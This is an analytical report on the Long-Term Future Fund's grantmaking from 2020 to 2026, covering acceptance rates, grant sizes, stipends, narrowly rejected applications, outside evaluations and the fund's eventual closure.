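Between May 2023 and March 2024, the LTFF approved 159 of the 825 applications it decided, or 19.3% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The approval rate was almost twice as high in the previous 16 months. The later period includes the hold on approved grants, the public appeal and the recovery that followed.

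| Period or report | Grants | Paid | Average grant | Grants per month | Accepted, without desk rejections | Accepted, with desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 | 3 | Not published | 16% |
| May 2021 report | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,100 | Unclear | 26% | 19% |
| July 2021 report | 18 | $0.98 million | $54,600 | Unclear | Not published | Not published |
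| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $61,200 | 7 | 54% | Not published |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 | 20 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | 13 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Between the last two periods, monthly spending fell by 36%, from $760,000 to about $488,000. The average grant hardly changed, but the number of grants per month fell by 37%, so the LTFF appears to have coped with the shortage by making fewer grants.

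The fund's managers decided 75 applications a month in the later period, compared with about 55 in the earlier period if the 327 grants made then were 37.4% of the applications decided. They desk-rejected about 14 a month in both periods, but the number they rejected after a full evaluation rose from about 20 a month to 47. An increase in irrelevant applications therefore can't explain the lower acceptance rate, unless the managers had also become less likely to desk-reject them.

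At the earlier acceptance rates, the LTFF would have approved between 309 and 336 of these applications instead of 159. The roughly 150 to 180 additional grants would have been worth $5.7–6.7 million at the average size, or $3.1–3.7 million every six months. The fund's August 2023 budgets suggested a larger loss of $3.9–4.5 million every six months with the bar at 2.9. The somewhat lower estimate here makes sense, because the bar was that high for only part of the period and the earlier rates already include some months at 2.5. But the estimate also assumes that applicants were as good as before, and the managers thought they were getting better.

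### What the average hides

The average grant stayed the same, but the median rose from $18,000 to $30,000 between the lists of public grants in the two reports, by Bergal and colleagues and by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

| Size of public grant | January 2022 to April 2023 | Per month | May 2023 to March 2024 | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 52 | 3.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| $5,000 to $99,999 | 183 | 11.4 | 107 | 9.7 |
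| $100,000 or more | 26 | 1.6 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Total | 261 | 16.3 | 128 | 11.6 |

The LTFF made far fewer small and large grants. The monthly number of mid-sized grants fell by only about 15%, and their average size rose slightly, from about $30,000 to $32,000.

Large grants accounted for roughly three-quarters of the fall in monthly spending on public grants. The 26 in the earlier list cost $4.35 million, or 43% of the total, and included $401,537 for a new academic group at the Centre for the Governance of AI and $316,000 for SERI MATS. The nine in the later list cost $1.46 million, or 29%. The mix of grants therefore changed as well as the number. The fund may have become less willing to pay for whole programmes and teams, or such applicants may have gone to larger funders. The lists include only successful grants, so they don't show which explanation is right.

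Making fewer very small grants saved almost no money. The 52 in the earlier list cost about $150,000 in total, less than the one grant to Manifold Markets. They include $745 to help someone take part in a machine learning safety programme and $800 for a university admission fee. Many of these grants supported people at the start of their careers, whose applications might well have scored between the old bar and the new one. Refusing similar applications may have saved the managers some time.

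Fewer small grants could mean losing projects like Joshua Clymer's. The fund gave him $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which the managers liked partly because it was so cheap. He wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on harder ones, where a non-expert could not check the answers. He and his co-authors found that it often did not, even when they were fairly confident that it was capable of answering correctly. They published a paper and a benchmark.

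Grants had become much smaller before the shortage began. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report has a median grant of $42,000 and an average of $61,100, which is raised by two grants of $200,000 or more. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 grants averaging about $54,600. By the following year the fund was making many more grants, and a fifth of the public ones were for less than $5,000. Plentiful money and an open application form seem to have brought in many small requests, so a fall in the average grant is weak evidence of a funding shortage.

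### How managers set stipends

Most LTFF grants paid for people's time, so the fund could also have saved money by paying each person less. Parikh described its usual method for setting pay in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work in the same place, and took roughly 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for about that much, the manager approved the request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount in light of factors such as the applicant's past work. The chair and the head of EA Funds then reviewed the amount.

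For example, the guide for someone who could earn $150,000 at a company was $105,000 a year. Managers would probably have approved a request for $110,000 unchanged, but might have considered $140,000 too high. They were more likely to reduce a high request than to increase a low one, so an applicant who did not know the going rate, or was too modest to ask for it, could end up with less than an equally qualified applicant.

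Parikh defended the level of pay by pointing out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Grants also came without health insurance, an office or much security. Habryka thought self-employed people should generally get 20–40% more than employees to cover such costs. By that measure, a stipend of $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or 50–58% of the industry pay in the example.

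In the comments on the forum version by Bergal and colleagues, one reader asked why the fund did not match academic salaries, since so many grantees were doing academic research. Another replied that much of a professor's reward is prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer. Commenters also disagreed about what academics earn. One found a computer science professor at Berkeley earning over $300,000, and another found an assistant professor earning about $150,000. A reader whose organisation provided health care in rural Uganda found it hard to reconcile spending $100,000 on one person's six months of AI safety work with the more than 50,000 patients the same money could treat there.

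After the FTX collapse, Habryka was considering much lower stipends but was unsure how growing attention to AI risk should affect that decision. The attention might bring in new money and end the shortage, or it might bring in more researchers, whose competition for grants would lower pay anyway.

### People who received two grants

Comparing grants to the same person is the best available test of whether stipends fell. Nine people or pairs appear in both lists for broadly similar work, with the length of funding stated each time. For the three who appear more than once in the earlier list (Bushnaq, Crossman and Smith), the table uses the closest match.

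| Grantee | Earlier grant, per month | Later grant, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague | $12,100 | $16,000 | +32% |
| John Wentworth | $15,000 | $16,700 | +11% |
| Skyler Crossman | $10,800 | $11,700 | +8% |
| Logan Smith | $6,700 | $6,700 | 0% |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $8,000 | $7,200 | −10% |
| Samuel Brown | $7,800 | $6,900 | −13% |
| David Udell | $8,300 | $6,700 | −20% |
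| Garrett Baker | $8,000 | $5,800 | −27% |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $8,300 | $6,000 | −28% |

The combined monthly amounts fell by only 2%. But the five people whose funding fell were all doing AI safety research on about $8,000 a month, and their rates dropped by an average of 20% even though they had gained experience. Udell's later grant also had to cover computing costs. The LTFF may therefore have quietly lowered its usual rate for less established researchers while paying well-known ones such as Wentworth at least as much as before.

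Nine cases are too few to be confident about this. Some people may have moved somewhere cheaper, worked fewer hours, found other income, or asked for less because they knew the fund was short of money. The comparison also leaves out anyone who applied again and was rejected, or who took a job because the stipend was too low.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI risk, is a clearer example of a grantee who asked for much less than he could have earned elsewhere. He requested a stipend of $71,000 for a year and received $121,575, including money for contractors and other expenses. Zhang and colleagues thought his YouTube channel, where a typical video got 100,000 to 200,000 views, had been surprisingly influential for the money. But he had published no new videos in the previous year, and they considered his other projects less successful. The manager in charge still thought those projects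 were worth significantly more than the fund's marginal grants.

### Why a low acceptance rate can mislead

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded 34 of 211 applications, or 16%, a smaller share than during the shortage. Yet its managers said in December 2020 that they generally funded every application that met their standard. The mix of applicants explains at least part of the low rate. The November 2020 round drew three times as many applications as the previous round, but the LTFF counted only twice as many good ones. If 30 of 100 applications had been good in the earlier round, 60 of 300 would have been good in November, and the share worth funding would have dropped from 30% to 20% without any change in the standard.

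Acceptance rates in the spring 2021 round were even closer to those of 2023–24. Bergal, posting as abergal (2021), reported in *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* that the fund had received 129 applications and desk-rejected 33. The May report lists 25 grants from that round, or 19% of all applications and 26% of those fully evaluated. Two years later, during the shortage, the figures were 19% and 24%. But in 2021 Bergal expected the fund to approve three to four times as much money as in any of its previous five rounds.

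A low acceptance rate therefore does not by itself show that a funder is short of money. The managers gave stronger evidence of a shortage in 2023 when they said they had raised the bar and put approved grants on hold for lack of funds. The high acceptance rates from late 2021 to early 2023 may also have been unusual, since the later drop by half returned the rate to about its level in 2020 and early 2021.

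Acceptance rates also depend on which applications a funder counts. Bergal counted 263 grants from 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023, a rate of 30%. The payout report gives 37.4% for nearly the same period, but includes only applications that the managers had decided on. The 16% rate for 2020 is based on applications received, so the 30% is the fairer comparison.

### Approvals, payments and missing grants

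In 2023–24 the LTFF approved 159 grants worth $6.29 million but paid out only 141 of them, worth $5.36 million. The gap of about $927,000 is 15% of the money approved, compared with about 6% in the previous report. Zhang and colleagues did not explain the gap. Some applicants may have found money elsewhere or changed their plans, and some payments may have come later. In the second half of 2021, for instance, applicants withdrew from three grants worth $102,000 after Bergal and colleagues had approved them. The acceptance rate for 2023–24 drops from 19% to 17% if only paid grants are counted.

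The fund's own totals often disagree as well:

- The heading of *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021), gives a total of $2,123,577, but the text gives $2,081,577.
- The next report has $12.6 million in the heading, and $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid in the text.
- A retreat for winners of an AI safety contest appears in that report at both $72,000 and $54,543.
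- In her 2021 appeal, Bergal wrote that the fund had made 13 grants from 91 applications in April 2019, for $875,150. The official report for that round lists 21 grants with exactly the same total. The acceptance rate was therefore either 14% or 23%.
- In the 2024 report, the public grants add up to about $116,000 more than the stated payments allow, and 11 of them have dates in April, after the period ended. Without those 11, the fund made about 12 grants a month instead of 13.

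These bookkeeping differences are too small to explain the drop from 20 grants a month to 13. But they could easily account for smaller changes, such as the increase in the average grant from $37,200 to $38,000.

The public list for 2023–24 also omits 13 grantees, who received a total of $529,819 and asked the fund to leave them out. Their grants averaged about $41,000, compared with $27,000 for the 52 undisclosed grants in the previous report. Another 25 grantees, who received a total of $790,251, are listed without their names.

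Zhang described one of the anonymous grants in more detail to give donors some idea of what they were funding. The recipient was studying the security of new biotechnology and had found other funding for most of the year, so the LTFF paid only the remaining $17,000. Zhang consulted an academic in the field and checked the answer with another biosecurity researcher, but was still uneasy about relying so heavily on their advice. He thought the grant might have been the fund's most valuable in biosecurity that year. He had still become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants, because he suspected that some people requested anonymity just to avoid the annoyance of having a public funder. At least one other manager disagreed.

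### The bar after September 2023

The bar rose to 2.5 in late 2022 and 2.9 by August 2023, and it peaked around September. The managers lowered it after the matched donations arrived, and by the time they published the 2024 report, it was back to about its early 2023 level of 2.5. This reversed the increases caused by the LTFF's own lack of cash, but not the earlier one that followed the FTX collapse. An application that scored 2.3, enough for a grant in early 2022, still fell below the bar.

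The dates of the public grants loosely fit this account. The list has seven grants in each of December, January and February, then 16 in March. The March grants total $1.12 million, far more than any other month, but almost half of that went to two grants. One was $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research, and the other was $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs short research events and fellowships.

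Zhang and colleagues expected the bar for funding to stay fairly stable for some months but to vary more in the long run than it had up to 2022, because the fund now depended more on individual donors. They hoped to find larger donors and build up a reserve that would last longer. In early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund tried returning to application rounds, partly to reset its thresholds while the available funding was changing quickly.

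### A higher bar for interpretability

While the general bar was falling, the managers became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. They thought other funders and employers now supported it much more, and they wanted to encourage applicants to try other kinds of AI safety research. Zhang and colleagues called the change mild to moderate and said they were still broadly optimistic about the field.

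Even a mild change could affect many applicants, because 29 of the 128 public grants in the 2023–24 list were for interpretability, totaling about $1.5 million, or 30% of the money. After the change, the managers could reject an interpretability project that would have passed in another subject, so a rejection would not necessarily mean that they considered the project weak or that the fund was short of money.

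The LTFF's grantees had helped popularize the subject. Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. He and his colleagues, including another grantee, Hoagy Cunningham, used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the patterns were easy to interpret. Anthropic later published similar research that attracted much more attention, and Zhang believed the company had hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had supported.

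Zhang called this work by both groups some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, though he stressed that he was not an expert. A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that only Anthropic's results were convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but could not settle it himself. If the critic was right, the success of this line of research is weaker evidence of the value of the LTFF's grants than Zhang's description suggests.

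Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn their interpretability research into academic papers, with help from outside writers. They had changed how a language model behaved by adding to its internal activity while it ran. The fund's managers thought the research was good and that publication would draw useful criticism from academics. But better ways to steer models could also make AI products more profitable and speed up the development of more powerful systems. Zhang thought the fund had probably made the right decision, but said its managers often found this trade-off difficult.

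### A grant that split the managers

Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds websites and other resources for people interested in AI safety, received $99,330 for a year. About $66,000 was for stipends to cover the equivalent of 1.25 full-time jobs, and the rest was for software and other expenses. A volunteer, Bryce Robertson, was already working on the projects full-time and wanted to be paid.

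The manager in charge strongly supported the application. Two others examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the bar. The organisation had about 15 projects, and some managers worried that it was doing too many things at once. They also doubted the quality of the results and feared that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through these websites might think less of the field.

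Habryka was not especially excited by any single one of the organisation's projects, but he had heard from many people it had helped. He thought good support work often consists of many small favours that are hard to document. For example, one of the organisation's leaders had helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles's videos.

The managers voted, and the grant passed. This fitted the fund's usual preference for one manager's enthusiasm over mild approval from everyone.

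The fund did not publish the scores, but the height of the bar matters a lot when managers disagree about an application. If two of three managers give it a 2, the third has to give it at least 3.5 to pass a bar of 2.5, and at least 4.7 out of 5 to pass a bar of 2.9. If the first two give it 1.5 instead, even a 5 from the third brings the average only to 2.67, which passes at 2.5 and fails at 2.9. A higher bar therefore excludes some of the risky projects that hits-based giving is meant to fund, along with projects that everyone finds only decent.

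The managers sometimes compared an applicant with other people rather than with a number. When Gabriel Mukobi asked for help with tuition for a master's degree at Stanford, they compared him with the MATS (formerly SERI MATS) graduates they were only just willing to fund. Some doubted his proposed research, and they were unsure about paying for master's degrees in general. But they thought he was better than the typical MATS graduate at choosing a direction and motivating himself, and that a university would give him more support than independent research, though perhaps less guidance from AI safety researchers. They awarded him $40,680. He finished early, did not need all the money, and was accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to.

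Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they described at length were probably not representative of the fund's average grant, and certainly not of its marginal ones. Miles was well above the funding bar, and Clymer's project cost almost nothing. Only the disagreement over Alignment Ecosystem Development, and perhaps the comparison with MATS graduates, gives donors much idea of where the managers set that bar.

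## November 2023 and late 2024: the applications it narrowly turned down

In November 2023, Parikh and Zhang described ten projects that the LTFF had very narrowly rejected for lack of money. They disguised the details and based each entry on one to three real applications from about the previous three months. Their August post had covered budgets from $100,000 to $10 million because nobody knew how much donors would give. By November, Parikh explained, the managers had a better idea of what they could pay out each month, so they could say much more precisely what another dollar would fund.

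About a year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published a similar list of nine projects from the previous six months, but this one included narrow acceptances as well as narrow rejections.

### The projects on the lists

The ten projects from November 2023 would have cost $467,000 in total, with a median of $35,000, and nine of them were about AI. The nine from late 2024 would have cost $566,000 in total, with a median of $50,000, and seven were about AI. The three projects from the two groups that weren't about AI concerned Australia's ability to withstand a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, safety standards for companies that make DNA to order, and terrorist uses of biotechnology.

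| Kind of AI project | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent technical research | 4 projects, $212,000 | 3 projects, $131,000 |
| PhD support | 1 project, $100,000 | 1 project, $175,000 |
| Career change | 1 project, $50,000 | None |
| Governance and policy | 3 projects, $80,000 | 2 projects, $65,000 |
| Field-building (attracting and training people) | None | 1 project, $50,000 |
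| Total | 9 projects, $442,000 | 7 projects, $421,000 |

Technical research outside universities and companies is the largest group, with seven of the 16 AI projects and 40% of the money. The two PhD students account for almost another third. The categories overlap a little, since two of the 2023 governance applicants mainly wanted help getting into policy jobs and could also count as career changers.

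### Six applicants near the bar

One applicant in 2023 asked for $50,000 to spend nine months studying knowledge in language models and building lie detectors for them. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading machine learning conference. An earlier, smaller LTFF grant had gone fairly well, but the results were not among the best 5% from the previous year's grantees. Few grantees could meet that standard, so Parikh and Zhang probably meant only that the work was good but not exceptional. On paper, this is the strongest of the four technical projects on the first list.

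The most expensive project on that list was a year of independent research for $130,000. The applicant wanted to use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks settle on one solution rather than another during training. The plan also covered interpretability, collective identity in AI systems, and corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The applicant had written several well-received posts, lived somewhere expensive and needed computing power. The project would have cost almost twice as much per month as the lie detector project. For the same $130,000, the fund could have paid for the lie detector project, a software engineer's career change and a report urging investors to press technology companies on AI safety.

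The engineer had worked at prominent technology companies for seven years. He asked for $50,000 for six months of courses, interview preparation and interpretability experiments on a program that plays Go. He had changed careers successfully before and had helped run a local effective altruism group.

A British fellow at a Washington think tank needed about $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer to help him get a green card. He already had informal job offers from the US government. If the offers were serious, funding him would have been a very cheap way to put someone who knew about AI policy into a position of influence. But many national security jobs are open only to citizens, so a green card might have been just the first step.

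The cheapest project in late 2024 was a $6,000 request from someone with a full-time job in industry to do interpretability research at weekends. The applicant planned to take the simpler patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a language model and write a short Python program to imitate each one. They would then replace the patterns with the programs and measure how much worse the model became at predicting text. If its predictions hardly got worse, the programs would be a good explanation of what that part of the model does.

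The largest request on either list was $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting when AI systems will behave reliably. The applicant had published in major journals and tested large language models for safety. About $58,000 a year was not extravagant, but the grant would have committed the fund for much longer than the few months it usually paid for. Managers had also hesitated to fund PhDs in the past because universities often pay for them.

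### How close the decisions were

A reader suggested that a list of projects just above the funding bar would be less discouraging. Parikh replied that those projects looked much like the ones just below it. He did not think quality dropped sharply at the bar, although it had at times in the past.

If Parikh was right, each of these rejected projects was about as worthwhile as the weakest projects the LTFF did fund. Which ones got funded could then depend on small accidents, such as which manager read the application or how much money had arrived that month.

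Another reader asked why the fund did not offer these people less money. If an applicant accepted 80% of the request and did the same work, each dollar would fund 25% more work. Parikh said the fund did this fairly regularly, but that a 20% cut was often unattractive given the applicants' other options. For example, the software engineer's grant would have covered half of his old salary, and a 20% cut would have reduced that to 40%.

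The bar fell again soon afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their 2024 report, they expected projects just below the November bar to be just above the new one. They advised donors to read the old list as projects the LTFF would narrowly accept over the next few months.

The fund's stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability complicates this for the AI projects. Four of the nine on the first list involved some kind of interpretability, and they accounted for $305,000 of the $442,000. The stricter standard could still have ruled out any of them that would otherwise have narrowly passed.

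The lower bar also helped new applicants more than old ones. Zhang and colleagues were telling donors about future grants, and did not say they had gone back to the people whose applications were on the November list. Those people would presumably have had to apply again, if they were still available and knew how close they had come to being funded.

Donors gave $470,000 in the five weeks after the first list appeared. Open Philanthropy's match brought the total to $1.41 million, enough to fund all ten projects on the list about three times over.

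### What readers cannot tell from the lists

The first list is good evidence that the LTFF was turning away AI safety projects its managers wanted to fund. Parikh and Zhang gave lack of money as the reason for every rejection on it. They also warned that these were a few of the most promising projects they had recently turned down and were not typical of the rest.

The list's ten entries are each based on one to three applications, so they represent between 10 and 30 in total. The LTFF was rejecting about 60 applications a month in that period, counting desk rejections, or roughly 180 in three months. The list therefore covers between 6% and 17% of the rejections. There could have been more near-misses, since Parikh and Zhang did not claim to have included them all.

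Parikh and Zhang were also speaking for themselves, and noted that others at the fund might not agree that these were typical near-misses. They were raising money at the time, which gave them a reason to choose appealing examples, but they also told readers who were unimpressed by the projects to consider giving the LTFF less. Parikh invited other grantmakers to get in touch if they thought the projects were better or worse than their own marginal grants. He was seriously considering a four-month investigation of what established organisations would do with extra money, to decide whether the LTFF should support larger projects instead.

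The late 2024 list is harder to use because it doesn't show which projects the fund rejected. The introduction describes them as projects the fund had narrowly rejected or accepted, while the closing lines describe them as at or just below the bar. A reader asked which ones had passed, and whether the closing lines meant that all of them had failed. The $421,000 for AI projects is therefore only an upper limit on what the fund rejected from this list, and the real figure could be much lower.

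The later descriptions also read more like recommendations. In 2023 Parikh and Zhang mentioned an applicant with less than three years of professional experience and the earlier grant that had gone only fairly well. The 2024 entries mention published papers, policy successes and growing memberships, but no comparable weaknesses. One organisation in Southeast Asia, for example, had grown from 20 to more than 250 active members and wanted $50,000 for another year. A donor cannot tell from this description why any manager hesitated to fund it. Even the region may be wrong, because the fund told readers to treat every proper noun as invented.

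The applicants on the second list look more accomplished overall than those on the first. Competition may have become stiffer, but the difference could equally come from a different writing style or the inclusion of successful projects.

One reader of the first list proposed a public competition to build a model that would predict which applications succeed. The fund would have had to release data on the failures as well as the successes, which outsiders don't have. Someone from the fund replied that it had approved fewer than a thousand applications ever, too few to justify a competition. Applicants might also learn to imitate whatever scored well.

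### Rejections for private reasons

Some projects that look good on paper have problems that the fund cannot make public. In August 2023, Zhang warned new funders about this in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, written under the name Linch (2023). If a project is fairly well known in effective altruism and still has no money, other grantmakers have quite possibly looked at it already and found something wrong. The projects left for a new funder are then worse than they seem, which economists call adverse selection.

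One of Zhang's examples was an application full of fashionable terms, with endorsements from people in the community. After reading about the work carefully and discussing it, he and his colleagues could not see how it differed from ordinary research that makes AI more capable. In another, an academic proposed a supposedly new line of research on existential safety. None of the managers knew the subject, so Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said the idea was already a common line of inquiry there.

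Other applicants had plagiarised, faked data or broken contracts, according to evidence that Zhang found credible. The most common problem among his examples was probably that the LTFF had supported the person before and found the results too mediocre to pay for more.

Zhang gave several reasons for keeping such judgements private. Some of the judgements rely on confidential information, and publishing them would take time, embarrass people with little power and put off good applicants. Other funders might also copy the LTFF's verdict without thinking for themselves.

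He chose these examples partly because they were interesting, so they exaggerate how often hidden problems decide a case. He wrote that the main reason for rejections was that the expected results did not justify the cost. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, an essay about work at the LTFF, says that when people heard the fund did not support a certain topic, the managers had usually just not found an applicant who seemed right for the work. A list of project descriptions can't convey that judgement well.

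Caution can also be a mistake. Zhang once began investigating an applicant because of mild concerns about their history, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his concerns had come true.

Austin, from Manifund, doubted that funders should put much effort into avoiding bad projects. He imagined 100 projects in which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all gives +600, while a selective funder might miss the valuable one. If instead two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything gives −1,000, and careful selection is essential. Austin thought the first case was more realistic. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, was more worried about harm, for example from a grantee who argues for AI safety in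 a combative and unconvincing way.

A harmful project can also get funded if its applicants try enough funders. If ten grantmakers assess it independently, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead. Zhang and several commenters therefore discussed sharing more information between funders. Parikh said the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so fairly regularly for about a year. Zhang acknowledged that sharing can also spread errors. A commenter, Yellow, objected that most of Zhang's examples were either serious enough for a public statement or subjective enough that each funder should decide alone.

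Niki Kotsenko, another reader, asked how much a past rejection should count against a project. It should count heavily if applicants mostly fail because they are unsuitable, but hardly at all if the funder mostly ran out of money. Nobody gave figures, but the LTFF's acceptance rates allow a rough estimate. At its earlier rates, the fund would have made 150 to 180 more grants in 2023–24, which is roughly a quarter of the 666 applications it rejected in that period. It would probably have rejected the other three-quarters anyway.

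Applicants usually could not tell which group they were in. Zhang said the fund did not normally explain rejections like those in his examples in any detail, and colleagues had once talked him out of sending fairly elaborate feedback. He would have liked to give more feedback if the fund had three times as many grantmakers. Without feedback, someone who had missed the bar by 0.1 might conclude that the idea was hopeless and not apply again when the bar fell.

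### Strangers and ambitious organisations

Some good projects may never have come close enough to the bar to appear on a list of near-misses. Rebecca Kagan, the former manager who thought the fund favoured people its managers already knew of, also criticised it for lacking ambition in her comment on Bergal's essay. A new organisation with a large budget, or an unfamiliar theory of how to reduce risk, takes a long time to evaluate. Managers with only a few hours a week found it easier to support individuals. When they considered a larger grant, they were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of the person or organisation.

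The two lists fit her account. Of the 19 projects, 17 were for one person, and the other two were for a team of three researchers and the community group in Southeast Asia. At least three of the 2023 applicants had ties to effective altruism or AI safety groups that Parikh and Zhang thought worth mentioning, which also shows that such ties were not enough to win a grant. But the lists are weak evidence for Kagan's view, since ambitious organisations may have applied to larger funders.

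Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. She thought a fair number of people could do the job well with proper support, though she had not done the hiring herself. Bergal was doubtful because, in her experience, less capable evaluators had sometimes wanted to reject a project she thought would be really good, or had missed a reason a grant might be bad. She often could not tell this from their summaries, so she felt obliged to read the whole application herself.

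Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested that junior managers should rate each project's potential for harm and pass only the risky ones to a senior colleague. This would have saved Bergal time, but the fund would still have missed good projects that junior managers wrongly rejected, unless someone checked those too. Bergal accepted that a different arrangement might be better overall. The fund's experiments with hiring people it was less excited about had made Parikh keener to create junior posts with proper management.

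Kagan and Bergal described two ways to lose a good project, through too little time and through poor judgement. More donations would not have directly fixed either problem. Nobody has published an estimate of how many projects the LTFF lost in these ways.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

In 2023 Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate more and advises them where to give, assessed the LTFF to decide whether to recommend the fund to its donors. Its researchers asked for information, identified the questions on which the decision depended and discussed them with the fund. They then investigated until they felt able to justify a conclusion.

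Giving What We Can decided to recommend the LTFF and to give it half of the money in its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* says that the LTFF had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. Giving What We Can's researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors in this area, but they found two significant weaknesses. The fund took too long to answer applicants, and its managers needed to record more, better and more varied reasoning. The researchers attributed both problems mainly to the fund's difficulty in keeping up with the growing number of applications.

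The finding about applicants supports the managers' claim that they had good projects to spend more money on. But the evaluation was brief, with Giving What We Can spending an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were also both part of Effective Ventures. And the evaluation compared the LTFF with only one other fund in this area, so its finding that there was no better option is weak evidence.

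That other fund belonged to Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, thought Longview's process needed less improvement than the LTFF's. Longview made fewer, larger grants and could spend more time on each. But he did not conclude that its grants did more good per dollar, and Giving What We Can split its money equally between the two.

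Townsend also thought a gift to the LTFF was more likely than one to Longview to pay for something that would otherwise go without money, because Longview often supported projects that another large funder would have paid for. If he was right, a rejection by the LTFF was more likely than one by Longview to end a project.

Giving What We Can reported no findings about the applications the LTFF rejected. Poor records would have made them hard to review anyway. If a manager had written only a line or two about an application, even a researcher with full access to the files would have struggled to tell whether it was rejected because of the idea, the applicant or the cost.

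Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF until the fund closed, and its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) confirms that the charity had relied on the LTFF since 2023. The charity has not extended the recommendation to the Transformative AI Fund, because that fund has new managers and a slightly different remit.

### What happened to rejected applicants

Neither the LTFF's reports nor the outside reviews by Sempere and Giving What We Can cover what happened to the people the fund turned down. There is no count of how many found other funding, continued without it or left AI safety.

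The only real clue from this period is Zhang's post on adverse selection, which says that other grantmakers or private donors later paid for many of the projects in his examples. Another manager spoke to several donors who had each paid for a project because they were confident the LTFF would approve it and they could act faster. In several of those cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

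These cases can't be used to estimate how many rejected applicants found other funding. Zhang was writing about projects that circulated among funders, and a manager is much more likely to hear about a project if another funder supports it than if the applicant takes an ordinary job. He was also describing projects turned down because of doubts about the work or the applicant, and did not say what happened to those turned down only for lack of money.

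The harm done by a rejection would also have varied widely among the applicants on the two lists. The weekend researcher had a full-time salary and might well have done some of the work anyway. The think-tank fellow could perhaps have borrowed the money for a lawyer. One PhD student in 2023 wanted $100,000 to finish a doctorate independently and switch its topic to alignment. Without the money, that student might have finished the degree on the original topic. The field would then have lost the research, though the student might still have worked on alignment later. The software engineer might have stayed in his job.

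Unlike Sempere, the fund knew who had applied, so it could have compared applicants just above and just below the bar fairly easily by writing to them a year later, though it would have needed a lot of applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants just above the bar did good work in the following year, compared with 30 of 100 just below it. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the grants had made no difference. If 10 to 30 applicants narrowly missed the bar every three months, the fund would have needed between ten months and two and a half years to collect 100 of them.

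## 2024 to 2026: the last years and the closure of the fund

The LTFF's last payout report, by Zhang and colleagues, ends in March 2024. The fund stayed open for another 28 months, but outsiders can only estimate what it spent. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to funders, estimates that the fund made 20 grants in 2025, totaling $1.2 million. That is fewer than two a month, compared with about 13 a month in the period before. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, so it may have missed private grants and late entries in the fund's database.

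The fund's lifetime total puts a rough upper limit on what it spent in its last 28 months. By the time it closed, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its published figures from April 2019 to March 2024 add up to about $25.3 million, which leaves at most $9.7 million for the early rounds of 2017 and 2018 and the last 28 months together. Even if it spent all of that in the last 28 months, it spent no more than about $346,000 a month, at least 29% less than in 2023–24. But if it spent only $1.2 million in 2025, as Manifund's count indicates, it could have spent up to $530,000 a month in the other 16 months. Either spending fell very sharply in 2025, or Manifund's count is too low.

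The fund's income is even harder to estimate, partly because its managers had started a second fund, the ARM Fund, in December 2023 for donors concerned only with AI. Some of those donors would probably have given to the LTFF otherwise. The LTFF's figures therefore understate how much its managers could spend on AI safety. By the summer of 2026, the ARM Fund had at least $2 million to give away.

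### The case for the fund in 2024

The LTFF's 2023 appeals for funding had described projects near the bar for a grant. In late 2024, one of its managers argued instead that the field needed somebody to do certain jobs, and that no other funder did all of them on a reasonable scale.

One of the fund's jobs was to judge technical AI safety research by people early in their careers who worked outside universities and large companies. Open Philanthropy still mostly made much larger grants. A new programme from Schmidt Futures, another large funder, excluded research on catastrophic risks. Smaller programmes often disappeared quickly. Anyone could post a proposal on Manifund, but proposals had to be public, and no funder was obliged to read them.

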